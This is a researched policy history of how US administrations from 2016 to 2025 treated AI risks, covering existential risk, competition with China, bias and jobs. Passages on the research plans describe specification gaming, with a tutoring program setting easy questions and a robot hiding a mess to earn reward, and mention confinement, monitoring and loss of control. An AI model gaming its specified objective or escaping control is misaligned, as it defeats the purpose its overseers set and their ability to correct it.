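An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Executive branch documents had linked AI with dangers on this scale before the 2023 edition of the research plan applied the term to general AI. The White House report of October 2016 mentioned human extinction but gave the idea little weight. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published a forecast called *Global Trends 2040*. It listed runaway AI as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The forecast described these as unlikely events with enormous consequences,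 hard to predict and expensive to prepare for, but it did not assign any agency work on runaway AI.

The White House began the next revision of the research plan with OSTP's *Request for Information* (2022), dated 2 February. Parker, the co-chair from 2016, was by then director of the National AI Initiative Office and publicised OSTP's work on AI that month in *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology* (Parker and Richardson, 2022). Four of the 27 members of the 2023 writing team had also worked on the first edition, so the change in the text did not come from an entirely new group of officials.

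Strategy 4 is about half as long in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) as in the edition before it. Its treatment of long-term safety changed as follows:

| Subject | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that changes itself | "Recursive self-improvement", with a definition | Same text | "Self-modifying AI", as one possible route to general AI |
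| Existential risk | Not named; a footnote cites a survey on "catastrophic AGI risk" | Same footnote | Named |
| Goals that go wrong | Goal misspecification | Same text | Specification gaming |
| Holding a system back | Confinement during evaluation | Confinement and "containment" | Neither |
| Long-term research tasks | Four | The same four | A general call for more research |

The new passage is again short. Under the heading "Building Safe AI", officials listed three long-term risks: "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", specification gaming, and the possibility that AI could become so entangled with daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can now predict.

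Specification gaming happens when an AI system learns to meet its designers' numerical requirements without doing the task they wanted done. For example, if a school rewards a tutoring program for the share of questions that pupils answer correctly, the program may learn to score best by asking very easy questions, which teach the pupils nothing. The earlier editions used the term "goal misspecification", which refers to the designers' mistake in choosing that measure rather than to the program's resulting behavior. The White House report used the term "reward hacking" for much the same behavior in its example of a robot that covered up a mess to earn its reward.

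Specification gaming is odd to classify as a long-term risk, because even a simple program can game a badly chosen score today. The danger grows with the program's capabilities. Officials placed specification gaming next to general AI, which may have given agencies the impression that they could deal with it later.

The 2023 wording had two advantages. The term "existential risk" makes clear how much might be at stake, which "long-term AI safety" does not. The sentence also covers general AI that arrives by "other means" than self-modification, so it does not depend on one theory of how the danger would arise. But officials no longer asked for any of the four kinds of research. They wrote only that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more study, so the 2016 text would have given a programme manager more guidance on what to fund.

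The council may have had good reasons for some of the cuts. By 2023 the most prominent AI systems were large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text, and a proof about software that rewrites its own code may have seemed to have little to do with them. That is a weaker reason to cut confinement and monitoring, which developers can also apply to language models. Monitoring survived in another form. The 2019 edition called for methods for the creation, evaluation, deployment and containment of AI, while the council now wanted methods for "creating, evaluating, deploying, and monitoring" it. Monitoring can warn people that a system is out of control, but they still need a way to stop it.

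Elsewhere in the chapter, in the 2023 edition, officials asked how much testing a system needs before release if its behaviour is partly random or cannot be fully explained. They also wanted mathematical methods for establishing the limits of a system's behaviour. Answers would help with advanced AI too, but officials did not connect this work to the existential risk they had named.

### What outsiders asked for in 2022

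The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, saw a conflict between the plan's Strategy 1, which called for research towards "general-purpose" and "human-like" AI, and Strategy 4, which treated the alignment of such systems as an unsolved problem. CSET's *RFI Response* (2022) recommended treating appropriate goals and alignment as "strong prerequisites" for any project with a realistic chance of producing highly general, human-like AI.

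The council partly followed CSET's recommendations. The 2023 edition drops the heading on human-like AI but keeps one on general-purpose systems. That heading need not refer to AI as capable as a person, because, as CSET pointed out, language models were already general-purpose in that people could use them for many different tasks. Strategy 4 does not make alignment a condition for building anything. CSET also asked for research on weaknesses in the software that many AI developers share, and the 2023 chapter adds a paragraph on this.

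The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) called for "forward-looking" safety research and warned that catastrophic harm could become more likely as general-purpose systems spread through the economy. The passage about AI becoming entangled with daily life expresses a similar worry. The institute also asked to whom AI systems should be aligned. The first two editions had left this unclear, since self-monitoring was meant to protect designers' goals and value learning was meant to discover users' goals. In the warehouse, the company that built the system and the manager who runs it may want different things. The 2023 chapter does not answer this question and mentions alignment only in a list of open questions about security.

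Neither organisation asked officials to name existential risk. The phrase may have come from another respondent, somebody in the government, or AI researchers' public warnings in spring 2023.

### How far the plans went

In 2018, respondents disagreed about how much the research plan should require of agencies. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, wanted officials to turn the plan's "ideals" into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency. The Select Committee on AI, made up of department and agency heads, would track progress and report to OSTP and OMB, which would check agencies' budget requests. The Software & Information Industry Association opposed mandatory research plans for individual agencies.

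The association's view prevailed in 2019. Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in that year's cover letter that the plan did not define specific research agendas for agencies' spending, only "an expectation for the overall portfolio". The 2016 letter was similar. An agency could therefore spend nothing on confinement or value learning without breaking any instruction in the plan.

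The first two editions defined recursive self-improvement and called for research on making it safe. The 2023 edition mentioned existential risk without defining it, and defined specification gaming without calling for any particular work on it. None of the three made an office responsible for long-term safety. The wording was also subject to revision, and in April 2025 the second Trump administration invited comments on a new edition. *Response to Request for Information* (Hopkins and Inglesby, 2025) is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's reply.

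## Falling behind as the main risk: competition and leadership

The research plan's two sentences on self-improving AI remained in the June 2019 edition. By then President Trump had signed the first executive order on AI, which dealt instead with the risk that the United States would have too little AI, or less than its rivals.

Transformer's critical history *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

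### Executive Order 13859

Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019. Its text, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), starts from the claim that the United States already leads the world in AI research and deployment, and that keeping this lead is of "paramount importance" to its economy and security. Five principles follow:

1. Drive technological breakthroughs in government, industry and universities.
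2. Develop technical standards, and reduce barriers to "the safe testing and deployment" of AI.
3. Train workers to develop and use AI.
4. Foster public trust, and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values.
5. Open foreign markets to American AI companies, while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The word "safe" in the second principle describes testing that officials should make easier. Safety comes up again only in passages about releasing government data. The reason given for the fourth principle is that the country needs public trust "in order to fully realize the potential" of AI. People who distrust a technology will not use it, so distrust is an obstacle to leadership. Officials therefore have a motive both to make AI trustworthy and to reassure people about AI that isn't trustworthy.

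The order does not mention accidents, biased systems, general AI or loss of control. It does not name China either, although its references to competitors almost certainly include China. It defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes and data sets. This definition suits a document about budgets, but nobody could use it to impose a duty about how a system behaves, because it covers only spending.

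Trump's order also required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and report their spending plans every year. NIST had 180 days to plan how the government would help develop standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. The national security adviser had 120 days to organise a plan, which could be wholly or partly secret, for protecting the American advantage in AI. But the order provided no new money, and agencies could decide for themselves how much AI spending was appropriate.

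An order about research leadership would not necessarily include rules on accidents or bias, so their omission alone proves little. In December 2020 Trump signed a separate order, 13960, on trustworthy AI within government. His administration's guidance to the agencies that regulate private companies is clearer evidence of how it viewed these risks.

### An "impossibly high standard"

Executive Order 13859 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise federal agencies. OMB did so in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, also known as M-21-06, which its director, Russell Vought, signed on 17 November 2020. The guidance covers only narrow AI outside government, so it excludes general AI. Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". He wrote that such an approach would deprive society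 of AI's benefits and could undermine America's position as the global leader.

The argument rests on a comparison between AI and what it would replace. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on a city's roads, and automated cars would kill 60. A regulator who refuses to approve the cars until they would kill only ten lets 40 more people die each year. The public may not see it that way, because each death caused by an automated car would make the news, while nobody reports on the people the cars would have saved. OMB therefore wrote that if an AI application reduces a risk, the rules should presumably permit it.

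This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and it is sound for cars, since regulators have decades of figures on human drivers. It works less well in three situations:

- **No record exists.** For an entirely new use of AI, OMB told agencies to consider the cost of going without it as well. That is reasonable, but it does not help them estimate the probability of a harm that has never happened.
- **Failures come together.** Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas one faulty software update could affect every automated car on the same morning. OMB did ask agencies to consider whether AI would change the type of errors, though not how to weigh a rare disaster against a good average.
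- **Other people bear the cost.** OMB presumed that companies would not invest heavily in AI for regulated industries unless it had significant economic potential. Heavy investment shows that companies expect to profit. It does not show that the public will come out ahead.

The think tank Brookings raised a different objection in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, mainly about the burden of proof. It thought OMB's ten principles, which included fairness, transparency and safety, were sensible in themselves. But agencies were to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, so the principles could work as a checklist for an agency to get through before it protected anyone, with no equivalent for an agency that did nothing. Brookings argued that some areas plainly needed new rules, such as hiring software and medical devices that change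 as they learn from new data.

The main purpose of OMB's guidance to regulators was to discourage regulation, but its appendix on assessing risk raised a concern close to loss of control. It warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system may end up working towards something other than what they originally wanted, and do harm as a result. The research plans called this problem goal misspecification. For higher-risk applications, OMB also asked agencies to consider the "capability control methods" available when a system fails, but it did not explain the phrase. It thought existing ways of managing risk would still be relevant, because delegating a decision to a person carries some of the same dangers. The guidance asked agencies only to consider the concern about control.

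Agencies had to send OMB their plans for following the memorandum by 17 May 2021, four months into Biden's presidency. The Department of Energy's *Regulations for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a single sentence in which the department reports that it "has no information" in response. Lawrence and colleagues found that most agencies had not filed a plan by late 2022. Brookings had feared that the memorandum would hold regulators back for years, but this is hard to check because so few of them engaged with it in public.

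### The commission that Congress set up

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published a much stronger version of the competitive argument. As NSCAI's *Preface* explains, Congress created the commission by statute to advise both itself and the president, and both branches nominated its 15 members. The commission drafted bills and executive orders but had no power to enact them. Its report is therefore evidence of the advice officials received rather than of Biden's policy, particularly as it came out only weeks after he took office.

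The commission did, however, have ties to the government and the industry. NSCAI reported that the executive branch had already adopted some of its earlier recommendations. Its members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two members abstained on some chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. These companies stood to gain from several of the proposals.

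Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* said that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It described China as an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some, and concluded that "we must win". Schmidt and Work wanted $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips in the United States. The commissioners named China openly, which Trump's order had not done. They also called the contest one of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

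NSCAI believed that winning the competition required better testing. According to its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The commission found that the usual methods for testing military equipment could not provide enough assurance, and called for "an entirely new type" of testing. It wanted NIST to supply standards, measures and tools. It also wanted agencies to design systems so that one failing part could not bring down the rest, and to keep monitoring them in use. Engineers worried about losing control of AI would want most of these measures too.

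The commission wrote less about general AI. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies" unlike those of humans. While drafting the report, the commission expected breakthroughs towards more general AI to be decades away and by no means certain, but thought the country should work towards them anyway. The final report acknowledged that general AI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment. This position is close to that of the 2016 White House report, but more enthusiastic about developing general AI.

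Safety organisations had asked for a different balance. The Future of Life Institute submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) jointly with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They accepted that the United States should try to keep its military and commercial edge, but wrote that great-power competition "cannot be the sole focus", because a single-minded pursuit of advantage could lead to arms races, accidents and unintended wars.

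They wanted the Defense Department to reward staff for finding faults, so that a programme manager under pressure to deliver would not skip safety tests. They also wanted emergency lines to rival governments, because two automated systems might escalate a conflict within a fraction of a second. They called for regular talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies, and asked intelligence forecasters to give general AI "particular attention", citing its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

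The commission's recommendations partly matched their requests. It recommended talks with China and Russia about military AI, more research on robust systems, and a senior official for responsible AI in each department critical to national security. The comment may not have influenced these recommendations, since the commission was already working on testing and ethics. The commission went against the main request by keeping competition with China as the reason for nearly everything else.

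In November 2024, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went much further and urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach general AI first, MeriTalk reported. Advisers in Washington had treated general AI as a distant research goal in 2021, but by 2024 some of them saw reaching it as the aim of the competition.

### Chip controls and leadership under Biden

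Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. Governments can therefore restrict access to chips more easily than access to ideas, which spread through papers and people. In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department severely limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

NSCAI's *The Final Report* had already urged the country to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microelectronics. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan, and worked on existential risk at Oxford. He was evidently concerned about both China and catastrophe. According to Transformer, the policy came partly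 from a belief that the first country to build general AI would gain irreversible dominance.

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in the same month as the chip export controls. The Blueprint was voluntary, whereas the controls were legally binding. In autumn 2022, then, the administration was much more firmly committed to keeping the US from falling behind than to preventing harm to people's rights. This was partly because Congress had long ago given presidents wide powers over exports but had passed no comparable statute on biased software.

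The controls also show how little this part of policy depended on the party in power. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that restrictions on chips began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. They find similar continuity in American efforts to shape international standards. The administrations differed more in how they described AI.

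Biden's officials kept the word "leadership" but broadened its meaning. His executive order of October 2023 described leadership as both making technical advances and pioneering the safeguards for using technology responsibly. Under this definition, a country that built the most capable models but could not make them safe would not fully be leading. Nothing in Trump's 2019 order rules out calling such a country the leader. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had both leadership and safety in its title.

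### When does leadership support safety?

Critics often treat leadership and safety as opposing aims. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the race framing "corrodes safety by rewarding speed over caution". It also questions whether there is a race to win, since AI competition has no finish line and a country that advances quickly may speed up its rivals, who quickly copy new methods.

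There is some historical evidence that an arms race can leave room for safety standards. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union, while the country was also trying to keep its edge. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, thinks AI is going differently, and that an "unsubstantiated" story about an arms race is now used to justify military systems that fall short of established standards.

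Whether the goal of leading in AI supports a safety rule depends largely on who is harmed without the rule. If an army buys a targeting system that fails in rain, the army suffers, so it has good reason to pay for tests. The commission's chapter on testing relies on this reasoning. Companies have the same incentive when customers can see a product's faults and switch to a competitor. But if a model helps someone attack a hospital's network, or is used to reject loan applicants who never learn why, the developer may lose nothing. A government that values safety only because it helps AI spread has little reason to prevent such harms unless they cause a scandal.

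A company six months ahead of its closest rival can spend three months testing a model and still release first. With a one-month lead, the same tests would put it two months behind. The best argument that chip controls help safety is that a bigger lead leaves more time for testing. But the controls widen only the lead over China. An American laboratory's closest rival is often another American laboratory, and chip controls do not reduce the pressure between the two. A testing rule that applied to both would reduce it, since neither could gain by skipping the tests, and a comfortable national lead would leave time for them. Officials who say America is well ahead are therefore in a weak position to argue that it has no time for testing.

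How much a rule disadvantages a country also depends on whether its rival would adopt a similar one. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Published documents don't show how governments and companies behave, and the Chinese government may not enforce its own, but this agreement makes it harder to assume that every American precaution would give China an advantage. Transformer reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention general AI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan does mention general AI, but cautiously. If that is a fair picture of Chinese policy, Americans who rush towards general AI for fear of losing to China may be competing largely with each other.

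The competitive framing is hardest to apply to loss of control. A more capable product is usually more useful to its owner, but the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that this may not hold for a misaligned system, one that has learned the wrong objective. Making such a system more capable might make the outcome worse. Andrew Critch told the White House in 2016 that a government that reached general AI first and could not control it would have won nothing. Much of the dispute over whether leadership and safety conflict is about how likely this outcome is. People who consider it likely will see safety as a condition of winning, while those who consider it far-fetched will see safety work as a delay.

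### Dominance in 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and did not include safety among its stated aims. Trump also told officials to identify any agency actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this goal, and to suspend or undo them.

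In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues cite this line as an example of the most notable change they saw, a shift in framing in which the administration avoided the word "safety".

In July 2025, officials published the AI Action Plan that the January order had called for. Its first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Transformer lists the plan's main aims: reducing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, and increasing government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that month said the opening line made life very hard for people in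 China arguing for safety rules.

Yet the plan also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate the most capable systems for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also asked the center to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour.

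Officials conceded that nobody fully understands how the most advanced AI systems work, and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They proposed a research programme under the Defense Department's DARPA on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. Their reason was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

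The measures that survived were mostly ones that a government intent on winning would want anyway. Evaluations show what a rival or a terrorist could do with a model, and research on control makes AI more useful to the armed forces. Biden's order had also required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, and the Action Plan did not restore that requirement. One change of government is weak evidence for this pattern, and Republicans had other objections to Biden's order, including that it brought politics into AI. Loss of control was again mainly a subject for research, as it had been in 2016, though the military now had a use for that research.

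## Harm to rights, fairness and jobs

Officials who wrote about US leadership in AI treated harm to the public mainly as an obstacle to the technology's spread. Others wrote about the harm itself, which, unlike general AI, already existed in 2016. Some judges were using software to help decide who stayed in jail, and the White House expected automation to threaten millions of jobs.

### Bias without a biased programmer

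In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council discussed fairness just before safety. Its main example was a commercial tool that some judges used to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica had investigated the tool that May and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

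Both could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. Its flags are right 80 percent of the time in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20 percent), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 percent). The council called such tools "apparently biased" and stressed the need for good data, but did not choose between these two measures of fairness.

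It did correct the common belief that software is biased only if its developers are. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt had imagined a model that looks for false names on a website. People who invent a name often pick an unusual one, so the model learns to suspect any first name that appears only once in the data.

Suppose the site has 100,000 honest users, 500 of them from an ethnic minority, and each group picks names at random from its own separate list of 1,000 first names. About 100 people in the majority share each name, so practically none of them has a unique one. Each person in the minority has a 0.999^499, or about 61 percent, chance of sharing a name with none of the other 499. The model will wrongly flag about 300 people, all from the minority, and may lock them out of their accounts.

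The problem arose because the minority was small. Nobody singled it out, and the data represented the population accurately. The model still gets 99.7 percent of the honest users right, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy will miss the problem.

The council recommended that agencies take extra care with AI that informs important decisions about individuals, and that they review the terms of grants that pay for such systems in state and local government. Like the rest of the report, these recommendations were not binding.

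### Rules for the government's own AI

Trump gave civilian agencies binding instructions on AI in December 2020. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) lists nine principles that they "shall" follow, including accuracy, safety and accountability. Agencies also had to publish inventories of their AI systems and fix or retire any that broke the principles. The order does not cover defence or intelligence, and members of the public cannot enforce it in court. It mentions civil rights several times but does not use the words "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination".

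The order also does not mention general AI. Its closest reference to loss of control is an instruction that agencies should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use. That rule is sensible for a program that calculates benefits, but the drafters evidently assumed that agencies would be able to turn a system off.

Biden's science office took up discrimination directly. According to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), OSTP had announced the project a year before it published the result. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles. For a city that uses software to decide who gets housing benefit, they would mean roughly the following:

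- **Safe and effective systems:** the city consults the people affected, tests the software before using it, and keeps monitoring it.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** it checks whether the software treats groups unfairly, including through stand-ins for race such as postcodes.
- **Data privacy:** it collects only the data it needs, and applicants have some say over how it uses them.
- **Notice and explanation:** applicants learn that software was involved and why it turned them down.
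- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** they can take the case to a person who has the power to put it right.

In its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, OSTP called the misuse of automated systems "among the great challenges posed to democracy today" (quoted in Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*). The term "automated systems" is broad enough to cover a simple formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. It mostly leaves out a very capable model that a laboratory has not yet released, because that model is not yet making decisions about anyone. The Blueprint does not discuss general AI.

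The document was non-binding and allowed exceptions. OSTP's *About this Document* states that the principles may be inappropriate for some government purposes, and that police may sometimes need to withhold notice. Six years earlier, the White House's main example of unfair AI had come from criminal justice.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes trustworthy AI as reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the housing software, the city would decide who is responsible, identify who the software could harm, measure its errors, and then fix it or stop using it.

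NIST said slightly more about advanced systems than the Blueprint had, though it did not discuss general AI either. It warned that failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks. It also advised organisations to stop developing or using a system if "catastrophic risks are present", and it repeated the deactivation instruction from Trump's order almost word for word.

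OMB's memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, was much stricter. It required agencies to identify AI that affected people's rights or safety, and either adopt a set of minimum practices for it by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. For AI that affected rights, agencies had to look for large differences in performance between demographic groups, a check that would expose the flaw in Hardt's name filter. They also had to give people notice and a way to appeal where practicable. Agencies' chief AI officers could waive a practice if, for example, it would seriously impede critical operations.

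M-24-10 mentions dual-use foundation models (the 2023 order's term for large models that could pose serious security risks) but not general AI. It encourages agencies buying such models to ask for the results of red-teaming against discriminatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs, so a single contract could cover both bias and deception by a model.

In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) point out a large gap in the memorandum, which exempted grants even though the 2016 report had recommended that agencies review them. They describe public housing officials who bought security cameras with a federal grant for fighting crime, then used facial recognition to track their tenants and used the recordings to justify evictions. The housing department found that this broke no rules, but it banned automated surveillance in later grants. Bateyko and Levy searched more than 40,000 notices of civilian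 grants from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes had conditions or selection criteria specific to AI.

### Jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) appeared a month before Obama left office. It gave two estimates, 47 percent and 9 percent, of the share of American jobs that automation might threaten over the next decade or two.

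The estimates differ so much because the researchers counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, drew on experts' judgements about whether machines could take over whole occupations. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks that make up each job. For example, a bookkeeper might spend most of her week entering invoices and the rest advising clients. The first method may classify her occupation as at risk, while the second is more likely to classify her job as one that will change, since somebody still has to advise the clients. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, because employers may not adopt a machine that could do the work, and new jobs may replace the old ones. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, and other businesses added slightly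 more.

The White House economists made their own estimate for driving. They took each driving occupation and judged what share of its jobs self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially change:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share affected | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,300–495,910 |
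| School and special bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 151,670–202,220 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 108,580–180,960 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,170–168,620 |

The share is low for school buses because someone has to look after the children even if the bus drives itself. Including about 364,000 self-employed drivers, mostly working for ride-hailing services, the total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. The economists did not subtract new jobs that the technology might create, and they warned that the change could take decades.

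The economists expected low-paid workers to suffer most. According to the report, 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. These figures are doubtful, because the accompanying chart labels them as median probabilities of automation, not shares of jobs. The economists also thought that highly educated workers would be fairly safe because AI could not replicate creativity or human judgement. That reasoning now looks weaker, since language models have become good at writing and programming, which are often well paid.

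The report described the harm to individuals as serious, noting that workers displaced in earlier decades still earned at least 10 percent less ten years after losing their jobs. The White House wanted more education and training, stronger unemployment insurance, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. It also wanted more investment in AI because it expected AI to make the country richer overall.

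In the cover letter, officials called general AI "unlikely" within 20 years. Two of them, Holdren and Smith, had called it "very unlikely" in October. They did not explain the change, which may mean nothing.

The next administration was much less worried. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, told the news site Axios that AI taking American jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Trump's 2019 executive order on AI treated workers mainly as people who needed training to build and use AI.

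The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) again addressed workers. It made supporting them one of its eight guiding principles, called for collective bargaining, and opposed uses of AI that "worsen job quality" or "encourage undue worker surveillance". The tasks it assigned were modest. Biden's economic advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The Labor Department had to report on how agencies could help displaced workers, publish good practices for employers, and explain how existing law, including the rules on paying for hours worked, applied when employers used AI to monitor staff.

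So the emphasis had moved from how many jobs would disappear to how employers treated the people who still had them. One likely reason is that the predicted losses had not arrived. People still drove most trucks, and unemployment was below 4 percent when Biden signed the order. Another is that the main remedies from 2016, such as a national system of wage insurance, needed funding from Congress, while a president can tell the Labor Department to write guidance without it. Concern about catastrophic risks from AI is a poor explanation for the declining attention to job losses, because jobs had dropped down the agenda by 2017, years before officials gave those risks much attention.

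### Counting the requirements of the 2023 order

The case that newer fears crowded out rights is more plausible. Biden's order dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, and its section on safety came first. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, listed the order's requirements by policy area for the Congressional Research Service:

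| Policy area | Requirements | Federal bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Federal use of AI | 29 | 40 |
| Safety and security | 27 | Over 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | 10 |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 6 | 9 |
| International leadership | 6 | 7 |
| Worker support | 4 | 2 |

Chun and colleagues treat this ranking, which puts workers last, as a "loose sense of priorities". By that measure, safety had three times the weight of civil rights, but the result depends on how one groups the rows. Civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and workers together have 28 requirements, one more than safety and security. The safety row also covers matters such as labelling AI-generated images and protecting banks from hackers, so it does not measure concern about catastrophe.

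The totals also depend on what is counted. Harris and Jaikaran tabulated tasks with explicit deliverables and left out those that Biden could only encourage independent regulators to take on, some of which concerned discrimination in lending and housing. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements and sorted them by section and by issue. "Equity and civil rights" was near the top of the issues, though hiring AI experts into government had the most requirements.

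A more basic problem is that each requirement counts as one, however much it does. The minimum practices in M-24-10, the strongest protection for rights in any of these documents, came from a single item in the row for federal use, and convening a meeting on discrimination counts just as much. A long list of reports may also change less than one rule with a deadline, and *On the Executive Order*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the order mostly demands reports, almost all of them from within the government.

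Deadlines are better evidence that rights and workers were a lower priority than safety. Stanford HAI found fixed deadlines for 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section, but only 64 percent in the civil rights section and 50 percent in the sections on workers and privacy. Under earlier AI orders, agencies had verifiably completed a much larger share of tasks with deadlines than of tasks without them. The rights section may have fewer deadlines because some of the work, such as enforcing civil rights law, has to continue indefinitely.

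The kinds of harm that the order mentions provide another test for crowding out. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that they include discrimination, deception, breaches of privacy and harm to children. The order was also the only document in the comparison to cover the displacement or disempowerment of workers, though the comparison included 16 policies from nine AI developers as well as European and Chinese regulations.

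This is good evidence that official documents continued to list present harms, but the comparison with companies is less informative than it seems. The companies' policies were mostly rules about what customers may do with a model, and a developer has little reason to forbid customers to automate jobs when that is part of what it sells. The mapping also left out the companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, and it records only whether a document mentions a harm, not how much anyone intends to do about it.

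These counts cannot show by themselves that rights were crowded out, because they describe one order and include no earlier period for comparison. The sequence of documents does allow a comparison over time. Before October 2023, the Biden administration's main texts on AI and rights were a white paper and a voluntary framework. By March 2024, agencies were bound by a memorandum that could require them to stop using an AI system. Rights may have received a smaller share of officials' attention than before, but the government's commitment to protecting them grew.

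That commitment depended on who was president. After Trump revoked Biden's order, OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with a memorandum that kept minimum practices for "high-impact" AI but dropped the specific duties on equity. The new memorandum also exempted grants, according to Bateyko and Levy.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to address worker exploitation, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

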